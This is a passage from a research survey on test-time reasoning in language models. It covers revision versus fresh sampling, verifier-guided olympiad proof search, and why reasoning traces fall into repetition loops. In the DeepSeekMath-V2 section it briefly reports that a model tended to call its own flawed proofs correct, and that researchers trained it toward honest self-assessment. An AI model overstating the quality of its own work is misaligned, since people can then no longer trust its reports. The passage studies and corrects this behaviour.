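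This comparison held the number of solutions equal but not the amount of computation. Models reasoned much less when they had an earlier solution to look at, so the independent attempts used more reasoning tokens.

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared revision with majority voting at an equal number of generated tokens and found that revision did worse. The tests used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH500. With the 7B model, two methods that criticize and rewrite an answer scored 3.6 to 10.1 points below the majority vote. When the 1.5B model had to decide whether to retry, it judged all its answers correct and never retried.

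These are small models without long reasoning traces, and stronger models may revise better. *Multi-Dimensional Reference-Free Refinement for Autoformalization* (2026) found that, for translating mathematics into formal language, repeated sampling suited weaker models and repeated revision suited GPT-5.4.

The results from Meta are more favorable. In *Rethinking Thinking Tokens*, Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues (2025) compared one long trace with two kinds of revision. In *sequential refinement*, the model repeatedly rewrites a single solution. In *Parallel-Distill-Refine*, it writes several drafts in parallel, condenses them into a short summary or selection, and uses that to write the next drafts. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 76.9% on AIME 2024 with one long trace, 81.5% with sequential refinement and 86.7% with Parallel-Distill-Refine.

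All three results are for a budget of about 49,000 tokens, which counts only the tokens on the path to the final answer. The parallel method also generated many drafts that were discarded, so some of its gain came from drawing more samples. Sequential refinement discards nothing, so it is a fairer comparison with the long trace. However, the experiments capped o3-mini's output at 26,624 tokens per call, so the single trace probably couldn't use the full budget.

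In another test, Madaan and colleagues did give both methods the same total computation, 442,000 tokens per problem. Sequential refinement ran for 17 rounds and scored 90.4%, while the parallel method scored 90.6%. With thirty problems and sixteen runs, that is a difference of one attempt out of 480. The parallel method's advantage was that it would finish sooner. The main comparisons don't include a majority vote, so they don't show whether either kind of revision beats fresh attempts.

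Adding a separate step to analyze errors before each revision raised o3-mini's score on AIME 2025 from 73.1% to 77.9%, but scores for the other three combinations of model and exam changed by between −1.0 and +1.3 points.

### Gold-medal scores on olympiad proofs

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) has six problems worth seven points each, and contestants must write complete proofs. A majority vote doesn't work for proofs, because two correct ones can look different. The system needs a way to judge each proof, and the same judgments can guide revision.

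Huang and Yang's procedure solved five of the six problems from 2025, whether it used Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok-4 or OpenAI's GPT-5. The evaluation group MathArena had tested the same models by having each write 32 solutions and pick its best, and they scored between 21.4% and 38.1%.

The gap is large, but total computation wasn't equal. Huang and Yang ran the whole procedure repeatedly until it produced a correct solution, and they don't compare its token use with that of the 32 solutions. Revision, strict checking and extra attempts could all have contributed. MathArena later ran the procedure on a 2025 university contest, where it raised Gemini's score from 57.7% to 94.5%. This is good independent evidence that the procedure works as a whole, but it doesn't show how much each part contributed.

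In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained the checker instead of relying on instructions. Mathematicians scored proofs as 0 (fatally flawed), 0.5 (minor errors or gaps) or 1 (complete), and a verifier learned to predict these scores. The verifier could predict the right score but report a flaw that didn't exist, so the researchers also trained a *meta-verifier* to judge whether the reported flaws were real. With this addition, the average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, although the meta-verifier itself rated them.

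They then trained a model to write a proof and assess it honestly. Before this, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found errors in them. For output in the right format, the reward is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m$$

where $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score the model gives itself, and $m$ is the meta-verifier's rating of the self-assessment. A worthless proof that the model presents as perfect earns 0. If the model admits that the proof fails and explains why accurately, it earns 0.24. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1.

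The trained model worked on 31 problems that countries had proposed for the 2024 IMO. It started each one 32 separate times and revised each proof until it gave itself a perfect score or reached a limit, which was set at between one and eight attempts. Shao and colleagues report that the average score rose substantially as they raised the limit, so revision helped. Selecting among the proofs also helped, because the one the model rated highest was much better than the average of the 32.

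They scored that test with their own verifier, so any flaw it consistently misses would inflate the results. They also didn't test whether generating new proofs with the same amount of compute would have worked as well.

For the hardest problems, the system began with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. In each later round, it paired the 64 best proofs with eight verifier reports each, which produced 512 revisions. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds. According to human expert graders, the system solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human scored 90. These scores come from revision, heavy sampling and a trained checker together.

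In *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026) combined the two approaches. They used DeepSeekMath-V2 to reward a 30-billion-parameter model during training, then ran the model in Huang and Yang's procedure. Its score rose from 21 points in direct attempts to 35 with the procedure on IMO 2025, and from 15 to 35 on the 2026 US olympiad. Human experts graded the proofs from the procedure, but an automatic grader scored the direct attempts, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

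On the US olympiad, one revision with one check took about as many tokens as a new draft. The median first draft took 106,000 tokens, the median revision 83,000 and the median check 28,700. A fair control would give the model a fresh attempt for every round of revision, but Li, Zhan and colleagues don't report one.

### How much each round adds

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed figures by round. It describes NVIDIA's system for the 2026 IMO, which used three versions of the company's Nemotron 3 Ultra model to write, check and revise proofs. Official graders gave the system 30 points, one more than it needed for gold.

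In one development test, a single version of the model had 51 problems left without an accepted proof after its first round of drafts. The table shows how many of these had an accepted proof after each later round:

| Round | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems with an accepted proof | 18 | 29 | 34 | 35 | 40 | 42 | 43 | 44 | 44 |

Two rounds of revision produced 29 of the 44 successes, and the last rounds added very little. The model judged its own proofs here, so some could be wrong. But in a related experiment, human experts graded 14 proofs that the system had accepted only after revision and found 13 fully correct. The remaining problem had a faulty statement. So most of the progress was probably real, although fresh drafts might also have solved some of these problems.

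Another experiment gives some idea of what fresh drafts would add. Three models from other companies graded the best proof for each of 30 problems, for a maximum of 210 points:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| 128 first drafts from one version of the model | 135 |
| 256 first drafts from the same version | 139 |
| 128 first drafts from that version and 64 from another | 159 |
| Up to eight rounds with the first version, 128 proofs per round | 180 |

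Drawing more drafts from the same model barely helped. Adding drafts from a differently trained version helped much more, and used about as many tokens as the 256 drafts. Revision scored highest, but eight rounds can involve 1,024 proofs, so the computation wasn't equal. The problem set also favored revision, since it included ten problems that Moshkov and colleagues had chosen because an earlier run of the same kind of search first solved them between rounds three and eight.

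In the competition itself, revision contributed less. The system got full marks on four problems. Three of those proofs came from the first round, in which it wrote up to 384 drafts per problem, and one came from a round of revision. After the time limit, the system kept working on problem 6, where its submitted proof had earned one point. Its eighth round produced a proof that independent mathematicians unofficially gave four points.

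### Does revision repeat the original mistake?

A new pass over the whole solution often works better, at least on open-ended tasks. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write trick questions for a psychological test. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, though the tempting answer is 10.

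Each model had to write four such questions without copying any from existing tests. Three models judged the questions, and a question failed if any judge found that it broke a rule. The original model then explained what had gone wrong, wrote itself advice and tried to replace the failed questions.

The share of valid questions rose from 23.0% to 44.1%. The models replaced only the questions that had failed, so the share couldn't have fallen. When a replacement also failed, it broke the same type of rule 85.4% of the time, somewhat more often than the 74.7% expected from random failures with the same mix of types.

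A calculation from the published averages suggests that much of the gain came from having another try. About 27% of the replacements were valid, only slightly more than the 23% of first attempts that were. Telling a model to try again, without reflection, also worked about as well as two of the three kinds of written advice.

However, the average combines two versions of the task that had different results. When models had to invent questions, about 13% of replacements were valid, compared with 17% of first attempts. When they had to find existing trick questions from outside the test, the figure rose from 29% to 44%. Perhaps learning that a familiar riddle wasn't allowed helped them rule it out, but this didn't always happen. OpenAI's o4-mini chose a well-known question about lily pads, wrongly said it wasn't in the test, and chose it again after the judges had rejected it.

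A wrong proof differs from a copied riddle because a verifier can point to the line in the proof that fails. But the repeated riddle closely resembles Qwen3-14B's repeated answer of 147, since in both cases the model had a chance to revise and produced the same thing again.

### What a reliable checker contributes

A checker can choose among finished solutions, identify what the model should fix, and decide when to stop. Its mistakes matter most in deciding when to stop, because accepting a wrong proof ends the search, while a correct proof that it rejects can stay in the pool for later rounds.

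Strict rules reduce wrong acceptances at the cost of rejecting many correct proofs. Moshkov and colleagues measured this on 300 difficult proofs, using 16 judgments of each:

| Judgments that must call the proof correct | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| At least 14 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| At least 12 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

Repeating a check helps only if the checks make different mistakes. Suppose a verifier misses a flaw 30% of the time. If its mistakes were independent, five checks would all miss the flaw only $0.3^5 \approx 0.2\%$ of the time. In practice, a model can miss the same flaw every time. One worthless proof in NVIDIA's test got full marks in all 24 judgments from the three versions of the model. It relied on an invalid claim that columns could be rearranged freely, and Li, Zhan and colleagues' model made the same kind of mistake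 on problem 6 of IMO 2025.

A longer search is more likely to accept a wrong proof, even if such mistakes are rare. If each wrong proof had a 0.1% chance of passing, a search that produced 1,000 wrong proofs would have a 63% chance of accepting at least one.

A trained verifier isn't necessarily reliable. In *LeanPRM* (2026), a trained verifier that chose among 16 proofs picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for random choice. Another verifier, trained on different data, accepted about 79% of proofs, though only 30% were correct.

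Revision can work better than fresh attempts when the model gets a reliable verdict on its first answer. *ReAPO* (2026) tested this on AIME 2025 by giving a small Qwen3 model a second try after a verifier had judged its first answer. At large budgets, this method matched the success rate of 2,048 independent attempts with about 1.7 times fewer responses, though independent attempts did slightly better at very small budgets. A problem counted as solved if at least one response was correct, so the system would still need a checker to find that response.

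Feedback isn't always enough, though. In Gu and colleagues' programming tests, models saw the error messages from their failed programs, but independent attempts still did better than revisions. Gemini 2.5 Pro submitted the same program three times in one chain of revisions while the same test kept failing.

Even a perfect formal proof checker can confirm that a revised proof is still invalid without showing whether it is closer to a valid one. *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (2026) warns that bad revisions can accumulate over many rounds and lead the search away from a correct proof. Its method therefore has a language model compare each revision with the best proof so far, and keeps the revision only if the model judges it more promising.

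## Why do some traces get stuck repeating themselves?

A trace usually gets stuck because the model can't find the next useful step and writes something easy instead, such as a fact it has already stated. Each repetition makes another more likely, until the model has almost no chance of stopping. Small distilled models at low temperatures are the most prone to this. Word-for-word loops are rare in the large open-weight models of 2026, even on research-level mathematics.

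### Which models loop, and on which problems

In December 2025, Pipis and colleagues reported how often nine open reasoning models loop on AIME 2024 and 2025. They generated 20 traces of each problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, and counted a trace as looping if the same 30-piece string occurred at least 20 times. These were the rates at temperature zero:

| Model | Looping traces |
|---|---|
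| R1 distilled into Qwen, 1.5B | 76% |
| R1 distilled into Qwen, 7B | 49% |
| R1 distilled into Qwen, 32B | 37% |
| R1 distilled into Llama, 8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

Larger models in the same family looped less. Cycle counts in *Topology of Reasoning* showed the opposite trend and were highest for the largest distilled model, so a high cycle count doesn't mean a model is prone to getting stuck.

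The two OpenThinker3 models learned from traces written by QwQ-32B, which rarely loops. A student that had copied its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop just as rarely, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that the extra loops come from what the students failed to learn. This argument is strong for OpenThinker3 but weaker for the distilled R1 models, because R1 itself wasn't among the nine models tested.

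Hard problems caused more looping. From each exam of fifteen problems, the researchers labelled as easy the five that a model solved most often at temperature 0.8, and as hard the five it solved least often. At temperature zero, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 13% of its traces on the easy problems and 51% on the hard ones.

Microsoft's two Phi-4 models looped more on easy problems. They often found and presented the answer, then repeated sentences like "We'll produce answer in plain text" until they ran out of tokens. They had more chances to get stuck this way on problems they could solve.

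Ordinary chat versions of Qwen and Phi-4 looped much less than the reasoning versions. Pipis and colleagues suggest this is because reasoning traces contain so much restating and backtracking, which gives the model easy things to repeat. Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to have reduced looping in the one case they could check, a comparison of Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which was trained with it, and Phi-4-reasoning, which was not.

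### An easy step can beat the right one

Suppose that at some point in a proof, a teacher takes the next useful step 70% of the time and restates an earlier fact 30% of the time. The useful step depends on the problem, and the student can't tell which of five possible steps is right. Restating a fact is easy to learn because it works the same way in every problem.

Pipis and colleagues calculated what such a student would learn. Let $p$ be the teacher's probability of restating and $n$ the number of steps the student confuses. If the student gives probability $q_0$ to restating and $q_i$ to step $i$, training tries to minimize

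$$\ell = -p\log q_0 - \frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i$$

The loss is lowest when each probability matches how often the teacher takes that action across all the situations the student confuses:

$$q_0 = p, \qquad q_i = \frac{1-p}{n}$$

With $p=0.3$ and $n=5$, restating keeps its probability of 0.3, while the other 0.7 is split into five parts of 0.14. At temperature zero the student therefore restates the fact, even though its total probability of moving forward is 0.7. The same probabilities then apply at the next step, so it restates the fact again. The teacher would have moved forward, because it gives the whole 0.7 to the right step.

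Restating wins whenever $n$ is greater than $(1-p)/p$, which is about 2.3 in this example. Confusing just three steps would be enough.

To test this, Pipis and colleagues trained a small network with 85 million parameters to navigate a *star graph*, in which a start point leads to a junction with five branches, each running to a separate end. The network is given all the links in a scrambled list and has to write a walk from the start to a particular end. There is just one way forward at every point except the junction, so the only difficult step is there, where the network has to look ahead to find the branch that leads to the goal.

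The training walks moved toward the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. At temperature zero, the trained network often looped between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in 5.48% of cases, although guessing a branch and staying on it would have succeeded 20% of the time. When the branches were shorter, the network learned to choose the right one and hardly looped.

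(The researchers retrained these small networks after someone found a bug in the original experiments. Some of the results changed, but the networks still looped.)

They found signs of the same thing in a real trace. An AIME 2025 problem splits the letters A to L into six random pairs, sorts each pair into a two-letter word, and asks for the probability that the alphabetically last word contains G. OpenThinker3-1.5B correctly counts the ways to pair the letters, then repeatedly explains that each word has two letters in alphabetical order, until it writes nothing else. To make progress, it needed to work out that if the last word contains G, no two of the letters H to L can be paired, because their word would come after any word containing G.

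The researchers cut this trace just before the final loop and had the student and its teacher continue it. At temperature zero, all five of the student's continuations looped and none of the teacher's did. The researchers also sampled 50 longer continuations from each model at temperature 0.7. By GPT-5's grading, 34 of the teacher's contained a key insight, compared with one of the student's. Both models continued from the same text, so that text can't be the only reason the student got stuck here. But this is a single trace, which the researchers chose as an illustration.

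### Making the same mistake again

A model can also loop while it's trying to move forward, if it makes the same mistake on every attempt. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this with a different set of training walks. At the junction, each walk took one of the five branches at random and followed it to the end. If that was the wrong end, the walk returned to the start and again took a branch at random.

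The network only has to give each branch a probability of 20%, which is not difficult to learn. It came close but made small errors, such as 25% for one branch and 15% for another. Its top choice stayed the same from one visit to the next 80% of the time, whereas it would have done so about 20% of the time if the errors had varied randomly between visits. At temperature zero, the network therefore kept going down a branch that had already failed. It visited its most-used branch nearly twelve times on average and reached the goal in only 44% of cases.

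The network may repeat itself partly because it copies its earlier choices. But its second choice also stayed the same in 60% of cases, and copying can't explain that, because at temperature zero the network never acts on its second choice and so had no earlier instance to copy.

A version with ten branches shows how a model can become more likely to retry a failed branch than to try any other. The training walks took the right branch half the time and divided the other half among four wrong branches, giving each 12.5%. Suppose the network can't distinguish any of the branches until it has tried one. After it returns from a wrong branch, it can identify that branch, and it has learned that the training walks take such a branch 12.5% of the time. The remaining 87.5% is spread over nine branches that all look alike, or 9.7% each, so the failed branch is now the most likely single choice. This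 is only the researchers' explanation, but the network did behave this way, and it reached the goal in just 15% of cases at temperature zero.

In a trace that resembles this, OpenThinker3-1.5B counts the eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. It correctly works out that the digits in the odd positions and those in the even positions must each add up to 18. It then sets aside the last digit, which is in an even position, but still requires the digits in the other three even positions to add up to 18. That would make the last digit 0, which isn't available. The model notices the contradiction, starts again from the divisibility rule, and makes the same mistake at least five more times.

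When QwQ-32B took over at the first contradiction, it found the error immediately in all five attempts at temperature zero. But when it took over later, after OpenThinker3 had fallen into another loop, listing the same sums repeatedly, QwQ-32B got stuck too. Apparently, continuing a confused trace can make a model get stuck even if it would have avoided the original mistake.

This kind of loop was easy to prevent in the star graph. When the training walks slightly favored untried branches, the network learned to do the same. It never revisited a branch at temperature zero and always reached the goal.

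### Why a loop is hard to leave

In both AIME traces, the model's confidence in its next token rose toward 100% once the final loop had begun. A model may learn this from rare examples of repetitive text. When Pipis and colleagues replaced one in a thousand training walks with a walk that went back and forth forever, the network began its walks much as before. But after it had returned to the start several times, it became almost certain to do so again.

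Common sampling methods can then make it impossible to leave the loop. Many systems use *top-p sampling*, which keeps only the most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches some threshold, often 90%, and discards the rest. If the loop's next token reaches the threshold by itself, it's the only one left to sample.

For example, suppose a model keeps repeating a 20-token sentence and gives each token a probability of 99%. If it sampled from all tokens, it would complete another copy with probability $0.99^{20} \approx 82\%$ and ten more copies with probability $0.99^{200} \approx 13\%$, so it would probably leave the loop fairly soon. With top-p sampling at 90%, it would never leave, because the repeated token alone exceeds the 90% threshold and all other tokens are excluded.

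Chen and Wang (2026) measured this in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* by giving eleven models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters text that repeated the same passage up to 200 times. With top-p sampling at 90%, between 71% and 100% of the passages offered no way out of the loop during the last ten repetitions, whereas all of them did without top-p. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 before applying top-p makes it easier to get stuck, because a token then needs a probability of only about 82% to become the sole option.

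The usual remedy is a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens the model has already used. Chen and Wang prove that a penalty of limited size can fail to break a loop if the model is confident enough. A penalty that keeps growing with each repetition eventually breaks the loop, provided that unused tokens keep some minimum probability.

But mathematics often requires legitimate repetition, such as copying an expression from one line to the next. One popular repetition penalty, DRY, grows with the length of the repeated text and lowered accuracy on GSM8K and MATH500 by 2.5 to 14.2 points. Chen and Wang instead based the penalty on how many times the same continuation had already occurred. This kept accuracy at its normal level, and only one of 1,800 test outputs ran to the length limit. However, the 1,800 outputs were lists and other structured text, not long reasoning traces.

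### Why temperature is only a partial cure

Raising the temperature reduced looping in every model that Pipis and colleagues tested. A higher temperature makes a model more likely to pick something other than its first choice, but it doesn't make the model better at identifying the right choice.

The example with the five confused steps shows the difference. At temperature $T$, an option with probability $p$ gets a new probability proportional to $p^{1/T}$. If every wrong choice leads back to the same decision, the student's prospects are as follows:

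| Temperature | Chance of restating | Chance of the right step | Average number of tries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | Never succeeds |
| 0.2 | 90% | 2% | 50 |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% | 10 |
| 1.0 | 30% | 14% | 7 |

Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 0.5 helps a great deal, but raising it from 0.5 to 1 helps much less. Even at an extremely high temperature, all six options would be equally likely, so the right step would have only a one in six chance. The teacher has a 70% chance of taking the right step at temperature 1, so it needs 1.4 tries on average.

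The star graph gave similar results when the training walks sometimes explored wrong branches. At temperature 1, the network's walks averaged 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. It reached the goal within the token limit about 72% of the time, while a perfect learner would nearly always succeed. When the network only had to choose branches at random, its errors were much smaller and temperature fixed the problem almost completely, raising accuracy from 44% to about 99% without making the walks longer than they should have been.

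The OpenThinker3 models look more like the first case. They rarely looped at high temperatures, but their traces were still longer than their teacher's. On the problem about pairs of letters, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1 increased the number of student continuations with a key insight from one to eight out of 50, compared with 32 for the teacher.

Liquid AI, a company that develops small language models, has since found a way to train loops out of a model. It had reported in *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* that training on example traces didn't fix them. The newer method, which it published in July 2026 in *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, changes the model's choice at the point where a loop begins:

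1. Generate many traces at low temperature and find those that loop.
2. In each of these, find the first token of the first repeat.
3. Collect up to 20 other tokens that the model considered plausible at that position.
4. Train the model to prefer these alternatives there, while keeping its other probabilities close to what they were.

This reduced looping from 10.2% to 1.4% in an early version of a 2.6-billion-parameter model from the company, and from 22.9% to 1% in Qwen3.5-4B at temperature zero. Accuracy on other tests also rose. The method has to be used sparingly because training for too long often created new loops.

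In the company's own model, loops most often started with the token "the" (11.4% of cases). Only 2.6% started with "Wait", so banning that word would not prevent most loops.

Before this training, Liquid AI's model scored better at higher temperatures, where it looped less. Afterward, it scored best at low temperatures. The company suggests that high temperatures may have seemed good for reasoning mainly because they prevented loops. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from two small models.

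### Number loops and statement loops

In January 2026, Duan, Pang and colleagues released LoopBench, a set of 700 tasks designed to provoke loops (*Circular Reasoning*, 2026). It has 100 tasks of each of seven types. Three types require long calculations: square roots, long division and Newton's method, which approaches a root by repeated correction. The other four are the Tower of Hanoi (moving a stack of disks between rods), puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, path planning, and logical paradoxes. The researchers instruct the model to write out every step.

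The researchers found *number loops*, in which the model repeats a sequence of digits, and *statement loops*, in which it repeats one or more sentences. At temperature 0.6, the 7B distilled version of R1 had number loops on 17.1% of the tasks and statement loops on 44.9%, compared with 19.0% and 0.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model of the same size. Statement loops are thus mainly a problem of reasoning models, as Pipis and colleagues had also found, while number loops affect both kinds of model.

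Some of the tasks are flawed, though. One asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places, but the root is exactly 9,999, so every decimal is zero. Duan and colleagues count more than 500 tokens of repeating digits as a number loop, so a model that writes each digit as a separate token could be marked as looping for giving the correct answer.

Another task has no solution. The goal is to find the shortest path through a four-dimensional grid from (0,0,0,0) to (9,9,9,9), changing one coordinate by 1 in each move. Apart from the start and the end, the path must avoid every point whose coordinates add up to a multiple of 3. The sum starts at 0 and changes by 1 with each move, so it can't get past 3 without landing on it.

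One of the logic puzzles contradicts itself. Sixteen people stand in a four-by-four grid, each with a number they can't see. Everyone knows that each row adds up to 50 and can see the other numbers in their row. In the puzzle, they all fail to work out their own number for 35 rounds, but each could do it immediately by subtracting the other three numbers from 50.

GPT-5 wrote the tasks, and the published examples don't show how many other tasks have such problems. These problems affect how to interpret the results. Duan and colleagues argue that statement loops begin when a model can neither solve a problem nor stop. No model can solve an impossible task, so LoopBench partly measures whether a model can recognize that there is no answer.

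### Does size matter after all?

Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. But their conclusion pools different families of models and both kinds of loop. Here are two of the families separately, at temperature 0.6:

| Model | Statement loops | Number loops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 distilled, 7B | 44.9% | 17.1% | 62.0% |
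| R1 distilled, 14B | 37.1% | 19.1% | 56.3% |
| R1 distilled, 32B | 36.0% | 14.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.4% | 18.9% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.4% | 22.0% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.3% | 26.4% | 30.7% |

The larger models had fewer statement loops in both families. At temperature 0.1, the distilled R1 models' overall loop rate also fell with size, from 92% to 76% and then 67%. In Qwen3, number loops became more common with size, which hid the drop in statement loops in the overall rate. Perhaps the larger Qwen3 models write out hundreds of digits more often, and some of those digits really do repeat. AIME problems rarely need long strings of digits, so the loops that Pipis and colleagues counted were probably mostly statement loops, on which the two studies agree.

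But training can matter more than size. An 8B model that learned from the updated version of R1 looped on 15.4% of the tasks, far less often than the 32B model that learned from the original.

The two studies' overall looping rates aren't comparable. Duan and colleagues also tested AIME 2025, where the 7B distilled R1 model looped on about 17% of the problems at temperature 0.1. Pipis and colleagues had found a rate of 49% at temperature zero on the two exams combined. The later study used a mild repetition penalty and a different definition of a loop. It also seems to have had only one trace per problem, in which case 17% is five traces out of thirty.

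The penalty and a higher temperature didn't eliminate loops on LoopBench. Even at temperature 1, the 7B distilled R1 model looped on 18.7% of the tasks, mostly by repeating digits. Leading closed models of 2025 looped less often. Claude Opus 4.1 looped on 4.7% of the tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 5.3%, nearly always by repeating digits.

### Repeating an idea before repeating the words

Before a statement loop begins, the model often repeats itself in different words. Duan and colleagues sorted sentences into 200 clusters by their hidden states, as *Topology of Reasoning* did. The trace began to alternate between the same few clusters well before the text repeated word for word. The sentences in these clusters included "Wait, let me think differently" and "This seems like a complex problem."

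Clusters of hidden states can group sentences just because they are of the same type, so this evidence is only suggestive by itself. But it is consistent with the AIME trace in which OpenThinker3 repeatedly found the same contradiction before getting stuck permanently. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* also reports that in a substantial share of failed AIME 2025 traces, the model repeatedly resumed from a step it had already found to be wrong, and that larger models did this less.

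Words like "but" and "wait" also became more common just before a loop. Duan and colleagues conclude that these words help trigger the loop by drawing too much of the model's *attention*, the weights that determine how much each earlier token affects the next one. They based this on a comparison of 50 looping and 50 normal samples. A stuck model would probably write "but" and "wait" more often anyway, so the words could be a symptom rather than a cause.

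One explanation for why loops continue is that the models gave most of their attention to the very beginning of the text and to the last 128 tokens. Once a loop fills those last tokens with copies of the same sentence, the model bases its next word largely on the copies and produces another copy. The hidden states for the same word also became almost identical from one copy to the next.

This account is reasonable, but the researchers observed the attention without changing it. Nearly identical text would produce nearly identical hidden states whatever caused the loop. A better test would be to reduce the attention to recent tokens during a loop and see whether the model stops repeating itself.

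### Can a monitor give a useful warning?

If the model starts going in circles before its words repeat, a monitor might catch the problem early. Duan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on hidden states from looping and normal text. It gives each new sentence $i$ a score $x_i$, which is higher if the sentence resembles looping text. The monitor then keeps a running sum:

$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + x_i - r)$$

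Here $r$ is the average score in normal traces. Ordinary sentences tend to bring the sum back toward zero, while a series of suspicious ones pushes it up. The monitor raises an alarm when the sum stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row.

Suppose $r$ is 0 and the alarm goes off once the sum has stayed above a threshold of 3 for two sentences. If the scores are −1, 2, −3, 2, 2 and 2, the sum is 0, 2, 0, 2, 4 and 6, so the alarm goes off at the sixth sentence. The single high score near the start has no lasting effect because the −3 after it brings the sum back to 0.

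Across eight models, the monitor detected 64% to 76% of statement loops before the text began to repeat, typically 1,300 to 1,900 tokens ahead. It also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal traces. Without the requirement to stay above the threshold, it detected 72% to 86% of loops but raised false alarms on 40% to 62% of normal traces.

The false alarm rate is surprisingly high given how the researchers describe the threshold. They set it at or above the highest sum in a separate group of normal traces. If that group had 50 traces, as the paper suggests, a new trace of the same kind should exceed its maximum only about one time in 51. Either the description is incomplete or the test traces differed from that group.

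The researchers tested the monitor on sets with equal numbers of looping and normal traces. In ordinary use, loops may be much rarer. Suppose that 1% of traces loop and that the monitor performs as it did on the 7B distilled R1 model, catching 74% of loops with false alarms on 24% of normal traces. Out of 10,000 traces, 100 would loop and the monitor would catch 74 of them. It would also flag 2,376 of the 9,900 normal traces. The share of alarms that are right would be

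$$\frac{74}{74 + 2{,}376} \approx 3\%$$

For the other seven models, it would be between 2% and 3%. To be right half the time, the monitor would need a false alarm rate of about 0.75%.

The same monitor would be useful for a model that loops often. At temperature 0.1, the 7B distilled R1 model had statement loops on 61% of the LoopBench tasks. At that rate, about 83% of the monitor's alarms would be correct.

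The harm from a false alarm depends on the response to it. Duan and colleagues insert an instruction such as "Conclude now and provide the answer." The 7B model finished its reasoning in 88% of looping cases when they acted on the early warning, compared with 80% when they waited for the repetition to start. They didn't report how often the answers were correct. If loops are rare, this gain wouldn't justify interrupting a quarter of all normal traces. A program that waits for repeated text would waste a couple of thousand tokens per loop but interrupt very few normal traces.

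### How common are loops in 2026 models?

A rate of about 1% is realistic for recent large models. Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, tested several on HorizonMath, a set of 113 mathematics problems that are mostly unsolved. They checked the traces of three open-weight models with the method from Pipis and colleagues:

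| Model | Looping traces |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0% |

Each model attempted each problem once, so the first two rates each represent about one looping trace, which is too few to rank the models. Finding no loops in 113 traces is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.6%.

The HorizonMath results still suggest a large improvement over the distilled models of 2025. Pipis and colleagues had speculated that any model might loop if the problem were hard enough, and unsolved problems are a demanding test of that idea. However, the group measured its highest looping rates at temperature zero, and developers usually recommend higher temperatures for reasoning models. The HorizonMath results don't show how often these newer models would loop at zero.

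The models often gave up instead of looping. On one problem, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote "I'm going to fail" and submitted a guess. Its failed attempts averaged 79,100 tokens on problems with known solutions and 54,800 on the hardest unsolved ones. All three open-weight models also changed approach more often as the problems got harder, judging by words such as "alternatively". Kimi K2.6 did so 1.45 times per 1,000 tokens on problems with known solutions and 3.41 times on the hardest.

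Developers still treat loops as a risk. *Jais 3* (2026), which covers a family of Arabic-centered models, describes an added training stage based on Liquid AI's method. It notes that when a model works as an agent, carrying out a task over many calls, one looping call can stall the whole task.

Low looping rates can also leave out traces that go in circles without repeating the exact words. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) edited models to suppress word-for-word repetition. On difficult factual questions, its models with 26 and 31 billion parameters often kept correcting themselves until they ran out of tokens. One spent thousands of tokens on the title of a television episode and wrote "I am looping" while doing so. Some outputs eventually settled into a fixed phrase that the detector could recognize, but others kept rewording the same doubts, so the detector never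 counted them as loops.

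## Does training on traces with more returns make a better solver?

Training on traces with more returns can make a better solver, although the benefit doesn't have to come from correcting mistakes. Small models improved more from reinforcement learning on number puzzles and Sudoku if they were first trained on examples that included backtracking. The best number of returns in the examples differed by task, and too many lowered accuracy. In mathematics, training on traces with more reflection also produced better models, but nearly all the improvement was in the accuracy of their first answers. A return can therefore be worth keeping in training data even if it did little to help the model that generated it.

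### Habits that reinforcement learning can build on

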